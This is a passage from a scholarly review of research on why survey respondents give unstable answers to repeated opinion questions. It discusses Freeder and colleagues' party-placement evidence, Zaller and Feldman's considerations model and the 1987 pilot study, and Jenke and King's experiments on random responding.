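The 0.88 comes from only a few dozen people, but larger panels show a similar pattern. In a British panel of 2,272 people interviewed in 1997 and 2001, the correlation was 0.32 for those who placed the parties correctly on no issues and 0.76 for those who did so on all four. Across the six comparisons with four-question scales, the correlations for these two groups averaged 0.34 and 0.82. The gap was smaller when the waves were only months apart, as in a panel that Freeder and colleagues ran between December 2015 and March 2016. This is probably because almost everyone's answers were more stable over such a short period.

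Averaging more questions hardly raised the correlation over time for people who placed the parties correctly on no issues, and Freeder and colleagues conclude that these people's opinions must be unstable. But firm opinions could produce the same result if people's views on one issue, such as taxes, don't predict their views on another, such as guaranteed jobs. Averaging then shrinks the differences in opinion between people as much as it shrinks the scatter in their answers. If each question has an opinion variance of 4 and a scatter variance of 6, the correlation is 4/10 = 0.4. Averaging four unrelated questions reduces the variances to 1 and 1.5, so the correlation is still 1/2.5 = 0.4. The low correlations for these people may therefore partly reflect a lack of constraint.

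The comparisons on single questions avoid this problem. On each of 38 questions, people who placed the parties or candidates correctly gave more stable answers than those who did not. The gap varied a good deal, and answers on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools were moderately stable even among people who failed the placement test. Freeder and colleagues also compared each person's answers across issues and found that people were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue if they had placed the parties correctly on it. Differences in age, general attentiveness or care in answering surveys can't explain this result, because each person is compared only with themselves. This result is the study's best evidence that vague questions are not the whole explanation.

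To estimate how many people hold stable views, Freeder and colleagues counted the people in groups whose correlation was at least 0.70. In the 1972–76 panel, these were the people who placed the candidates correctly on three or four issues, about 28 percent of the total. Estimates from American panels ranged from 25 to 50 percent, with most in the lower part of that range. In Britain, the figure fell from about 60 percent in the mid-1990s to 40 percent by the end of the decade, when the parties had moved closer together. People who knew the parties' positions but disagreed with their own party tended to give unstable answers too. Since only 70 to 80 percent of people who know the positions on an issue agree with their party, Freeder and colleagues lowered the American range to 20 to 40 percent.

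This estimate is rough because it treats everyone in a group as having stable or unstable opinions according to the group's correlation. Groups with correlations of 0.55 and 0.79 must each contain some people with firm opinions and some without. The panels also mostly asked about economic policy, where opinions may be less stable than on abortion or race.

### Real and borrowed opinions

Knowing where the parties stand could be correlated with stable answers for several reasons. A person who already has an opinion on health insurance may learn the parties' positions and choose the party that matches it. Someone else may adopt whatever her party proposes. A third person may have no view, but remember her party's position when the interviewer asks and give that as her answer. Freeder and colleagues don't take a position on which of these is most common, though they think the unstable answers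 of people who disagree with their party fit best with many people following their party's positions.

But random error alone would produce some of that instability. Suppose that 1,000 supporters of a party have fixed opinions on an issue, with 800 agreeing with the party and 200 disagreeing, and that the survey records 14 percent of answers wrongly. Of those who appear to agree in the first wave, 83 percent will appear to agree again in the second. Of the 284 who appear to disagree, only 58 percent will appear to disagree again, because 112 of them actually agree with the party and had their first answer recorded wrongly. People who appear to disagree with their party will therefore look less stable even if their opinions are just as firm.

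A borrowed opinion can still be an attitude. Most people rely on others for their views on complicated subjects, and a voter who has trusted her party on taxes for twenty years has a lasting evaluation that affects how she votes. If her party stopped supporting government health insurance, a voter with her own reasons for wanting it would have cause to object, while a follower would change her answer to match. Freeder and colleagues can't test for this difference because they chose periods in which the parties' positions stayed fairly constant.

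The difference also matters for representation. If most voters take their opinions from their party, a party that follows its supporters' opinions is largely following its own. Freeder and colleagues worry that party programmes could then reflect the interests of small groups within each party. This worry is about who forms opinions, so it would remain even if every answer were perfectly stable.

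### Politicians and the public

If vague questions make answers unstable, politicians' answers should be unstable too. Converse's American comparison couldn't test this, but Smith notes that Converse later had panel data from France, where some of the questions put to politicians and the public were identical. Freeder and colleagues cite this French research, by Converse and Roy Pierce, and a 1992 American study by Kent Jennings as evidence that political elites give much more stable answers than the public to the same questions.

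This counts against the idea that bad questions would make anyone look unstable, but vague questions may still explain some of the instability. A member of parliament who reads "Should the government do more about housing?" may connect it with a particular bill and understand it the same way every time, while a voter has to work out again each time what "more" means. Only the voter's answers would then vary because of the wording, even if she has a firm view on that bill.

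Elites may also have higher correlations because they disagree with each other more. If the variance in opinion among ordinary people is 4 and the scatter in their answers is 6, the correlation over time is 4/10 = 0.4. If the variance in opinion among politicians is 14, the same scatter gives 14/20 = 0.7. Freeder and colleagues have the same problem in their data because people who know the parties' positions tend to hold more extreme views. They got similar results when they measured how often people stayed on the same side and how far their answers moved, so differences in extremity don't explain their main finding.

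### Stable opinions outside the party packages

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), asked how much of the variation in answers is stable, rather than which people have opinions and which don't. They used a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, who interviewed 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and 513 of them again about six weeks later. His answer options described specific policies, with the current policy in the middle and the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side. This left people less room to interpret the scale differently each time.

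Lauderdale and colleagues divided the variation on each issue into three parts. Ideology is the part that a person's answers on other issues predict, assuming that everyone has a position on a single left–right scale. Idiosyncratic opinion is the part that those answers don't predict but stays the same across both waves. Instability is the rest. On average, ideology accounted for 14 percent, idiosyncratic opinion for 42 percent and instability for 45 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding).

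About three quarters of the stable variation was therefore unrelated to a single left–right scale. Opinions on marijuana and immigration, for example, were quite stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's other views. When Lauderdale and colleagues allowed for a second dimension of ideology, the ideological share rose to 24 percent, but instability stayed the same. This is a problem for any method that finds stable opinions by looking for party packages, and for averaging, which tends to obscure opinions that don't fit a package.

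Instability still varied with political knowledge, accounting for 51 percent of the variation among people with below-average knowledge and 38 percent among the rest. It also varied by issue, and answers about trade unions were the least stable. People's answers were more stable on which direction policy should move than on how far. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answers to "less", "the same" or "more", the share of variation due to ideology rose to 20 percent, and the increase came entirely from the share due to instability.

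They also applied a one-wave version of the model to state legislators. Ideology accounted for 55 percent of the variation among legislators, compared with 15 percent among citizens on the same issues. This comparison only measures constraint, because a single wave can't show whether the part of a legislator's answer that ideology doesn't explain is stable.

The finding of 56 percent stable variation is compatible with the estimate by Freeder and colleagues that 20 to 40 percent of people hold stable views. The first figure is a share of the variation in answers over six weeks and the second is a share of people over several years, so a person whose answers are partly stable contributes to the first even if she doesn't count towards the second. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that earlier accounts have overstated how unstable and incoherent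 the public's preferences are. Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2026), in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, analysed a British panel and found that idiosyncratic opinion is widespread and significantly affects how people vote. Many opinions in their data follow ideology, and others are unstable or copy a party's position, so they don't claim that idiosyncratic opinion replaces the older accounts.

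Lauderdale and colleagues suggest that the unstable 45 percent in the American data could come from misreported answers, random answers, reasons that happen to come to mind or real changes of opinion. With only two survey waves, they can't say how much each contributes.

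## Mixed considerations and Zaller's receive-accept-sample model

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argue that most people have no ready-made opinion on the exact question in a survey. Instead, people have a mix of often conflicting considerations, meaning any reasons or feelings that incline them to one side of an issue. Zaller and Feldman attribute most unstable answers to which considerations happen to come to mind when people answer. Like Schwarz, they think people construct an answer when asked, but they are mainly interested in what people construct it from.

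Zaller and Feldman took the idea partly from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who had interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman think Sartori is ambivalent, meaning he holds considerations on both sides at once. They think that this fits neither Converse's model, in which someone like Sartori who switches sides has no opinion, nor Achen's, in which he has a lasting position that the question measures badly.

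Their article starts from three axioms. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. They answer a question by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment. Chance partly determines which considerations are salient, though people are somewhat more likely to think of those they have used recently.

### From hearing an argument to giving an answer

Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, also from 1992, adds an account of how people acquire their considerations. He called it the receive-accept-sample model. A course handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, reproduces its four axioms, which amount to the following:

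- Reception axiom: the more mental effort people put into an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand political messages about it.
- Resistance axiom: people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but only as far as they have the background information to notice the conflict.
- Accessibility axiom: the more recently people have thought about a consideration, the more quickly they can retrieve it, or others related to it, and use it.
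- Response axiom: people reach a survey answer by taking an average of whichever considerations are "immediately salient or accessible".

Suppose a left-wing mayor has proposed the charge on cars, and Anna usually votes for the mayor's party. In February she hears a man on the radio argue that the charge would ruin small shops. She follows local politics closely enough to listen and understand, so she has received the message. She might dismiss it if she knew that the speaker runs a business association that campaigns for the opposing party. But she doesn't know this, and his point seems reasonable, so she accepts it. It joins the other things she has picked up about the charge, such as air quality and bus fares.

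When the March survey arrives, Anna has just walked home along a smoky street. Clean air comes to mind first, and she ticks "support". The evening before the June survey, she talks to a worried shopkeeper, and this time she ticks "oppose". Her stock of considerations may be the same in both months. In this model, persuasion means changing the mix of considerations, so Anna's answer can change even if nobody has persuaded her, and an argument can affect her even if she gives the same answer in the next survey.

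### Why people of middling awareness can change most

A message adds a consideration only if a person both receives and accepts it, so the chance that it does is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. When a message conflicts with people's predispositions, those who are more politically aware are more likely to receive it but less likely to accept it. The following invented figures are for supporters of the mayor's party during a campaign against the charge.

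| Political awareness | Receive the argument | Accept it if received | Receive and accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People in the middle row pay enough attention to hear the argument but often don't realise that it comes from the other side. *Repenser l'opinion* (2001), a French discussion of the book, likewise describes the media as most influential among moderately informed people, because the most attentive can resist and the least attentive hardly follow the news.

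The middle group doesn't always change most. If the campaign were intense enough that 90 percent of the least aware supporters heard the argument, 81 percent of that group would accept it, and they would change more than anyone. If the mayor's own party made the argument, its most aware supporters would have little reason to resist, and they would change most.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, uses a 2008 survey of registered American voters to illustrate both points. Even among poorly informed people, Democrats and Republicans were further apart on the Iraq war than on other issues. Zaller attributes this to intense political communication about the war. In general, well-informed people took the most consistent sides. Among the best-informed quarter, 73 percent of those who didn't support higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16 percent of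 those who supported them. Zaller sees little logic connecting the two issues and suspects that people were following their party. He acknowledges that informed people reasoning from their own values could produce the same figures.

### The response rule

Suppose supporting the charge is the liberal answer (left of centre, in American usage). If a person has L liberal and C conservative considerations in mind and answers from one drawn at random, the chance of a liberal answer is L / (L + C). With six liberal and four conservative considerations, Anna supports the charge 60 percent of the time. She changes sides between two waves if she draws a liberal consideration and then a conservative one, or the reverse, so her response instability is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent.

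If three considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, her answers become slightly more stable. Of the 120 ways to choose three considerations out of ten, 80 include at least two liberal ones, so she gives a liberal answer 67 percent of the time. Her instability is then 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44 percent.

| Considerations in mind, out of ten | Chance of a liberal answer | Response instability |
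|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 67% | 44% |
| 5 | 74% | 39% |
| 7 | 83% | 28% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

Zaller and Feldman expect politically aware people to give more stable answers because they recall more considerations. But if a person's considerations are almost evenly balanced, recalling a few more adds little stability. A lopsided mix has a larger effect. Someone with nine considerations on one side and one on the other would switch sides between two interviews only 18 percent of the time, even if she based each answer on a single consideration. Zaller's book gives a reason to expect aware people to have lopsided mixes too, because they reject more of what the other side tells them and so end up with more consistent considerations.

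The rule also reproduces the flat correlations in Converse's panel. Zaller and Feldman imagine one person whose considerations are 80 percent liberal and another whose considerations are 80 percent conservative, each answering from a single consideration. Each would switch answers 32 percent of the time, and in a population with equal numbers of each, the correlation between any two waves would be 0.36, however long the gap. This population closely resembles the one with 77 and 23 percent leanings that could also have passed Converse's test. The balance of a person's considerations replaces Achen and Erikson's lasting position, and chance recall replaces their random error. Researchers can't distinguish the two accounts using answers to repeated questions, so Zaller and Feldman tried to observe the considerations themselves.

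### The 1987 pilot study

The National Election Studies interviewed 457 people by telephone for a pilot survey in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June. In both waves, interviewers asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more or fewer services, and whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans.

A random half of the sample answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds while answering. Interviewers read the other half each question, but before taking an answer they asked what came to mind about its main phrases, such as "letting each person get ahead on their own". Zaller and Feldman called this the stop-and-think version. They intended the follow-up questions in the first version to capture what had produced the answer, and the stop-and-think questions to bring out a wider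 range of ideas.

Coders then sorted the remarks into more than 140 categories and noted which side each remark favoured. About three quarters clearly favoured one side. When two coders checked the same interviews, they disagreed in 10 to 15 percent of cases. The table below gives the share of people who made at least one remark on each side over the two waves.

| Question | Remarks after answering | Remarks before answering |
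|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed jobs | 26% | 63% |
| Government services | 42% | 69% |
| Aid to Black Americans | 27% | 71% |

Zaller and Feldman also used a broader measure of ambivalence, which added people who called a question tough, said that both sides had a point, or made a single remark that acknowledged both sides. On this measure, 36 to 48 percent of those who explained their answers afterwards showed some ambivalence, as did about 75 percent of those who stopped to think before answering.

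Much of the conflict appeared only when the two interviews were compared. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1987) describes a schoolteacher who in May emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher, again sounding sure, wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman suspect that once people have decided what a question is about, they stop looking for other ways to see it.

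To test whether mixed considerations predict unstable answers, they scored how far each person's remarks over both waves favoured one side. If people average their considerations, those with evenly split remarks should switch answers half the time and those with one-sided remarks should never switch.

| Share who changed their answer | Guaranteed jobs | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
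|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks after answering, evenly split | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| Remarks after answering, all on one side | 9% | 13% | 4% |
| Remarks before answering, evenly split | 37% | 46% | 43% |
| Remarks before answering, all on one side | 12% | 27% | 12% |

The differences are large and in the expected direction, although each evenly split group contained only 7 to 16 people. Across the full range of scores, the relationship was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons and narrowly missed significance in the sixth. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the shortfall from 50 and 0 percent to coding mistakes. Ordinary measurement error must also account for some of it. In their 1987 report, they found that the recorded answer contradicted a person's overwhelmingly one-sided remarks in about 5 percent of cases. They concluded that either the respondent had misspoken or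 the interviewer had written down the wrong answer.

### What stopping to think did

If people give unstable answers because they recall only a few considerations, making them recall more should help. Zaller and Feldman therefore expected the stop-and-think version to produce more reliable answers. Among the most politically aware 40 percent, it roughly doubled the effect of general ideology on answers to the three questions, as they had hoped. Among the least aware 40 percent, it did not strengthen that effect and may have weakened it.

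The results for stability over time were worse for the theory. Among people with low awareness, the correlation between the May and June answers was lower in the stop-and-think version on all three questions: 0.45 versus 0.68 on jobs, 0.43 versus 0.56 on services, and 0.53 versus 0.79 on aid to Black Americans. Highly aware people showed no consistent change.

A flaw in the design makes this hard to interpret. Only the version with remarks after answering invited people to say that they had no interest in the issue. In that version, 38 percent of the less aware gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent in the stop-and-think version. Those who did give an opinion probably had firmer views, which would make their answers look more stable. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which asking people for reasons led them to overlook their feelings and made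 their stated attitudes less reliable. This would mean that stopping to think brings a biased sample of considerations to mind. The explanation may be right, but the original theory predicted the opposite result, so the experiment doesn't support the theory.

A follow-up, *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller 1990), also had mixed results. Changing how a question framed an issue altered the pattern of support in two of four issue areas. If a frame brings the same considerations to mind each time, answers to framed questions should also be more stable than answers to the same questions without the frames, but Zaller found only modest evidence of this.

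### Ambivalence and nonattitudes

An ambivalent person has considerations that bear on an issue but has not settled how to weigh them, while someone with a nonattitude has none to weigh. One woman in the pilot opposed job guarantees in May and supported them in June. In both interviews she talked about the work ethic and the government's obligations, first to help the needy and later to ensure equal opportunity. She understood the question in much the same way each time and had relevant considerations in mind, so neither ignorance nor vague wording explains her switch very well. A man who opposed the guarantees both times looked stable, but in May he had worried about people who needed help, and in June he gave six reasons for his position and none against.

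Almost everyone in the stop-and-think half had something relevant to say. Even the least politically aware fifth averaged between two and three remarks per question, or slightly more on aid to Black Americans. This counts against the idea that much of the public has no reaction to such issues, but it doesn't show that these people had opinions. Interviewers assigned the two versions at random, so about a third of the less aware people who talked about an issue in the stop-and-think half would probably have said they had no opinion if the question had included that option.

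Zaller and Feldman admitted in 1987 that they could not distinguish people who were deeply torn from people who mentioned several ideas only because they were asked to talk. Some people, they wrote, might care so little about their competing thoughts that they might as well be flipping coins. These people meet the definition of ambivalence because they have considerations on both sides, but a council would learn no more from their answers than from nonattitudes. In the same study, interviewers asked people who had just answered a question whether they saw any problems with the option they had chosen. Their replies barely predicted their answers a month later, which suggests that people can name an objection without giving it any weight.

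Stronger evidence of real ambivalence comes from experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, which Zaller and Feldman cite. The researchers varied the questions they asked just before a question about an issue. People who had mixed feelings and said the issue was very important to them changed their answers by an average of 19 percentage points, while other people hardly changed at all. This resembles the test Converse had proposed for separating ambivalence from having no opinion, since people who answer at random should not respond to a new consideration. But the people who responded were a select group, and many ambivalent people may care much less about the issue.

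### Remarks as justifications

People who explain an answer they have just given may be defending it instead of reporting what led to it. Zaller and Feldman relied on psychological research showing that people can describe their thoughts fairly well immediately after a task. But in their own data, the correlation between the balance of people's remarks and their answer averaged 0.70 when they spoke after answering and 0.40 when they spoke first. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of this difference to coding errors, which were more common in the stop-and-think half. People defending their answers would also produce this difference, and in 1987 Zaller and Feldman had written that people were presumably more likely to list supporting reasons once they had committed to an answer.

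This also affects the link between mixed remarks and instability. Suppose Anna changes from "support" to "oppose" because she misread the question in June. If she then defends each answer, her remarks over the two waves will fall on both sides, and the measure will class her as ambivalent. Her score would then partly reflect the switch it is supposed to predict. Zaller and Feldman found that a score based on one interview barely predicted instability. They take this to mean that people are mostly unaware of their conflicting considerations, as the teacher was, but we would also expect this result if people were justifying their answers.

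The stop-and-think half provides a safer test because people made their remarks before answering. Those with mixed remarks still switched answers more often, but the relationship was weaker. Even these remarks aren't fully independent of the answers, since people had already heard the question and some may have made up their minds before they started talking.

### Keeping the verdict and forgetting the reasons

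The main psychological alternative is that people keep a running evaluation. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park, and later Milton Lodge and colleagues, argued that people often update an overall judgment as information arrives, store the result, and forget much of the information. Anna might hear about the shops in February and become slightly less favourable to the charge, then read about asthma in April and become slightly more so. In June she would report her current judgment. If asked why she held it, she would give whatever reasons she could still remember, which might not be the ones that had changed her view.

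On this view, the thoughts people can recall need not match their answers, and psychologists have found cases in which they don't. Zaller and Feldman therefore treat the correlations in their data as evidence for their model, though they acknowledge that the thoughts may not have caused the answers. The correlations are weak evidence against a running evaluation, because people who retrieve a stored evaluation may then think of reasons that fit it.

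Some of the 1987 results fit rather well with the idea that people store a running evaluation of an issue. Among people who gave their remarks after answering, the May and June answers correlated at 0.58 to 0.77, depending on the question, while the balance of their remarks correlated at only 0.35 to 0.56. A person's May answer also predicted the June answer much better than the May remarks did. Zaller and Feldman at first concluded that people probably answer from one dominant consideration and give little weight to the others they mention. By 1992 they had settled on the view that people average the considerations that come to mind, of which there may be only one. A running evaluation would explain the same figures, since it would last even as the reasons people recalled for it changed. Noise in the coding of remarks could also produce them.

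Zaller and Feldman accept that models of political attitudes will eventually have to include some form of running evaluation. They doubt that people keep one for each policy, because there are too many policies and most are obscure. All the evidence they knew of was about politicians. This distinction is plausible, because people see the same few leaders and parties in the news every week and can easily keep a tally on each. That may be part of the reason party identification was so much more stable than policy opinions in Converse's panel.

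### Where predispositions come from

The resistance axiom takes people's predispositions as given. It can explain why a conservative who follows the news collects conservative considerations about the charge, but not why she is a conservative. According to a summary of the book by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Zaller thought the messages of political elites played no important part in forming predispositions in the short run, though they probably had some effect over the long run. The model is therefore most useful for explaining how people who already have a political side form opinions on particular issues.

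Twenty years later, Zaller thought this had led him to leave out much of public opinion. In his 2012 essay, he still defended the core of the model but said that "Nature and Origins of Ideological Opinion" would have been a better title for the book. He had left out views that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes and fear of communism, and what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinions, which may not show up in polls but emerge later. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to the communists, although polls did not show such strong feeling. If politicians choose their positions by guessing what the public will want, some of the influence that the book attributed to leaders belongs to the public.

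Zaller also came to doubt that the opinions his model explains best matter much to the people who express them. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz showing that voters adopt their party's position on major issues but give it little weight when they choose a candidate. A person may accept most of a party's programme in return for the one policy she cares about. Zaller calls such opinions "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands". They could be perfectly stable and still be lip service, a possibility the book had not considered.

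Zaller, a former student of Achen's, now thinks the evidence on unstable answers shows both weakly developed attitudes and questions that are hard for anyone to answer. He accepts the finding by Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder that averaging answers to many questions makes people's opinions look much more stable and coherent. He maintains that unresolved ambivalence explains much of the extra randomness in less informed people's answers, but he doesn't believe his model fully explained the instability.

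## Stable leanings with partly random answers

A person can have a lasting opinion and still not give the same answer every time. In *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, King (2024) holds that preferences are stable and change only for a reason, but that people make errors when they answer surveys. In a May 2026 working paper, Jenke and King attribute a large part of response instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", or randomness in the person rather than the question. They compare a survey to a CT scan. Even a perfect scanner would produce two different images of the same patient, because blood flows and lungs move between scans. Achen and Erikson blamed vague questions for the scatter in people's answers, but Jenke and King think much of it would remain even with perfect questions.

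### Random utility and probability matching

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the charge on cars would be better for her than no charge. If she always picks the option more likely to be better, she will tick "support" every time. Jenke and King consider two models in which she sometimes doesn't.

In a random utility model, which is common in economics, a random error shifts Anna's judgment just before she answers, and she picks whichever option looks better. If the error is equally likely to be anything from −30 to +30 points, her 70 percent could become any figure from 40 to 100. She ticks "oppose" when the figure falls below 50, which happens one time in six.

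Psychologists have observed probability matching in people and many other animals. A respondent who does this chooses each option with the probability she gives it of being the better one. If she thinks "support" has a 70 percent chance of being better, she ticks it 70 percent of the time. This is a poor strategy, because she can expect to pick the better option only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if she always ticked "support".

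The two models can produce identical answers. If the random error ranged from −50 to +50 points, Anna would again tick "support" 70 percent of the time. But economists usually interpret the error as uncertainty about one's own judgment, so it should vanish if she knew the odds for certain, whereas probability matching would continue.

In either model, if Anna ticks "support" with probability p on each occasion and her two answers are independent, she switches from support to oppose with probability p(1 − p) and from oppose to support with the same probability. Her expected response instability is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is 28 percent in the random utility example and 42 percent under probability matching. Zaller and Feldman's rule gives the same formula when a person answers from a single consideration.

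Jenke and King define a preference as a fact about which option is better for a person, whether or not she knows it. Someone who has never heard of the charge still has a preference in this sense, because the charge would leave her better or worse off. If she has no idea which, she puts the odds at 50 percent and answers at random. Their model therefore allows for nonattitudes, because a person can have such a preference without having an opinion.

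### Repeating a question within one survey

Jenke and King took their method of repeating a choice within one survey from Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. In an example from Jenke and King's slides, a table compares a divorced 52-year-old Hispanic Republican with a married 60-year-old Asian American Democrat on 13 attributes, including their positions on abortion and the deficit. Clayton and colleagues gave people five choices of this kind, then repeated the first with the left and right profiles swapped.

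Clayton and colleagues used this design to rerun eight published studies with 3,289 people, on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigrants. Depending on the study, people made the same choice 73.0 to 80.7 percent of the time. The researchers assume that everyone has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ. The chance of switching answers is then 2τ(1 − τ), the same formula as before, with τ as the chance of answering against one's own side. If 25 percent of people switch, τ is about 15 percent.

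Clayton and colleagues use this figure to correct the results of such studies, dividing each estimated effect by 1 − 2τ. For example, if being an incumbent appears to raise a candidate's support by 10 points, the corrected effect is about 14. This correction is right only if no one answers purely at random. If half the sample did so and the other half never made a mistake, instability would also be 25 percent, but the effect would be 20 points among people with opinions and zero among everyone else.

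### Better wording

Jenke and King ran 59 surveys. The average instability they report, 23.0 percent, comes from 53 of these, although their chart labels only 34. They then tried to reduce instability by removing its supposed causes.

In four experiments, they compared older questions from the American National Election Studies with versions that the survey's designers had improved in 2008. Three experiments used questions about defence spending, government services and medical insurance, and the fourth used a question about how often people discuss politics. Instability rose slightly for two of the questions and fell by somewhat more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

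These experiments were too small to rule out a sizable effect of wording. Each had between 106 and 120 people, divided between the two versions (Jenke and King 2026, *Supplementary Appendix*). If a quarter of people switch answers, a difference of up to about 16 points between groups of this size could be due to chance. An experiment this small would not reliably detect an improvement in wording that cut instability from 25 to 10 percent. Pooling all four experiments would still leave a margin of about 8 points.

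A larger survey of 3,521 people suggests that the stability of answers depends a good deal on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer when Jenke and King asked their gender twice, but 53 percent did on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. In general, the longer people took to answer a question, the less stable their answers were. Jenke and King see complex questions as bringing out human randomness, and they advise researchers to write simpler ones. Achen would have called this complexity a flaw in the question. The two questions also differ in topic, since everyone knows their gender but many people may have no opinion on environmental regulation.

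The 53 percent isn't comparable with the 23 percent for questions with two answers, because people choosing at random would change their answer 86 percent of the time with seven points and 50 percent of the time with two answers. Someone with a firm position at point 6 might answer 6 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time and 7 a quarter of the time. If asked twice, she would give different numbers 62.5 percent of the time without changing sides.

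### The same prime twice

Jenke and King also tested the idea that people switch answers because different considerations come to mind. In one survey of 1,037 people, some groups saw a message shortly before the original choice and again shortly before its repeat. One message quoted politicians from both parties on the need for young leaders, and another gave statistics on how few women hold office. If the messages brought the same considerations to mind both times, these groups should have given more stable answers than a group that saw no message, but their answers were about equally unstable.

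However, the messages affected the two answers differently. Jenke and King report that the message about young leaders shifted people's choices by 11.3 points the first time and hardly at all the second time. The message about women had no detectable effect the first time but shifted choices by 10.8 points the second time. The experiment therefore didn't hold people's considerations constant.

Even a message that worked equally well both times might not have reduced instability. Suppose half of the respondents have six considerations for a candidate and four against, the other half have four for and six against, and everyone answers from one consideration drawn at random. Respondents in both halves switch answers 48 percent of the time. Now suppose a message gives everyone one more consideration in favour. The first half becomes more lopsided, and its instability falls to 46.3 percent. The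 second half becomes more balanced, and its instability rises to 49.6 percent. The average is still about 48 percent.

The result counts against the idea that people switch answers mainly because the preceding question reminded them of something different, but not against Zaller and Feldman's broader claim that people sample from a mixed stock of considerations. Jenke and King say that answers based on sampled considerations are "observationally equivalent" to answers based on lasting dispositions, and they accept that sampling may contribute to the randomness they describe.

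### Choosing when the odds are known

Jenke and King tested whether people answer randomly even when they know which option is better. In one survey, people voted for four offices, choosing between candidates A and B for each. They knew only that A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. A was therefore the better bet every time, but 45 percent of people did not consistently choose A. Across eight such studies, an average of 50.5 percent chose in a way that Jenke and King classify as stochastic. In some versions, they first checked that people understood the odds and corrected those who didn't.

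This test would miss some people who match probabilities. Someone who chooses A three quarters of the time has a 32 percent chance of choosing the same candidate for all four offices. If everyone behaved this way, only 68 percent would split their votes.

But splitting votes doesn't have to be random. A voter who expects A to be the better choice for three offices out of four might deliberately give B one of the four, or might not want either candidate's side to hold every office. In another version, people had ten votes to divide between two candidates in a single election, and anyone who divided them counted as choosing stochastically, but a person could always divide them seven to three by rule. The better test is a pair of surveys in which people were asked for one choice and later asked for it again with the candidates' odds exchanged, since they had no reason to balance one office against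 another.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't always choose the option they have reason to think is better. But Jenke and King supplied the beliefs, so the results provide little evidence of how many people have their own beliefs about a city-centre charge.

### Time and attention

People who spent about two seconds on a choice between candidates switched about half the time, as they would if they were answering at random. Instability fell as people took longer, then levelled off at about 22 percent after ten seconds. Jenke and King confirmed the pattern in an experiment with time limits, where instability was about 50 percent for people with two seconds to answer and 26 percent for those with six.

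The appendix says the time limit applied only to the repeated question. If so, people given two seconds would switch half the time however carefully they had first chosen, because a random choice between two options matches any earlier answer half the time. The experiment mainly measures how long people need to read a table of candidates. It is still useful because it shows that people can seem to have no opinion when they haven't read the question. The remaining 22 percent must have other causes.

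People may give unstable answers partly because they have other things on their minds. Jenke and King asked people how preoccupied they had been just before the survey with worries such as money, health and family. Instability was 21 percent among those who were not preoccupied at all and 13 points higher among those who were very preoccupied. In a separate survey of 237 people, preoccupied people also gave less stable answers to questions about abortion. A lack of opinions doesn't explain this very well, since a person who is worried about rent presumably still has views on abortion. But younger people were both more preoccupied and less stable in their answers, and they may also have fewer settled opinions.

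Jenke and King also used webcams to track where 609 people looked while choosing. The more a person's eye path across the table changed the second time, the more likely their answer was to change. To see how much of the difference came from the equipment, they filmed one person answering and had the tracker follow the same video twice. The two recorded paths were 258 units apart, compared with an average of 653 for respondents who answered twice, so most of the variation came from the people. This also fits the idea that people sample considerations when they answer, since someone who looks mainly at the candidates' parties the first time and their ages the second is judging them on different grounds.

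### Candidates and policies

Nobody has an opinion of a hypothetical candidate before reading about her, so people have to work one out from their views on parties, policies and character. The task tests whether they combine these views the same way twice, which they might not do even if each view were firm.

Clayton and colleagues compared this task with ordinary questions by asking 503 people both kinds, then repeating them about a week later. People chose the same candidate 79.5 percent of the time. They gave the same answer 86.7 percent of the time on the role of government in the economy, 90.7 percent on preferences for Black people in hiring, and 97.4 percent on which party they would vote for in a congressional election. Only 9 to 13 percent of people changed sides on the two policy questions, which would mean that they answered for their own side about 93 to 95 percent of the time.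 Some may have remembered their earlier answers. Both policies had also long been debated in public, and people might be much less consistent about a new local charge.

Similarity between the candidates explains some of the instability. Jenke and King found that people switched more often when the candidates shared more attributes, but about 20 percent switched even when the candidates differed on all six. They conclude that indifference can't explain most of the instability. But candidates who differ on everything can still be hard to choose between. A loyal Democrat may be ambivalent rather than indifferent when she has to choose between a Democrat whose character she dislikes and a Republican whose character she admires.

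### Leaning people and coin-tossers

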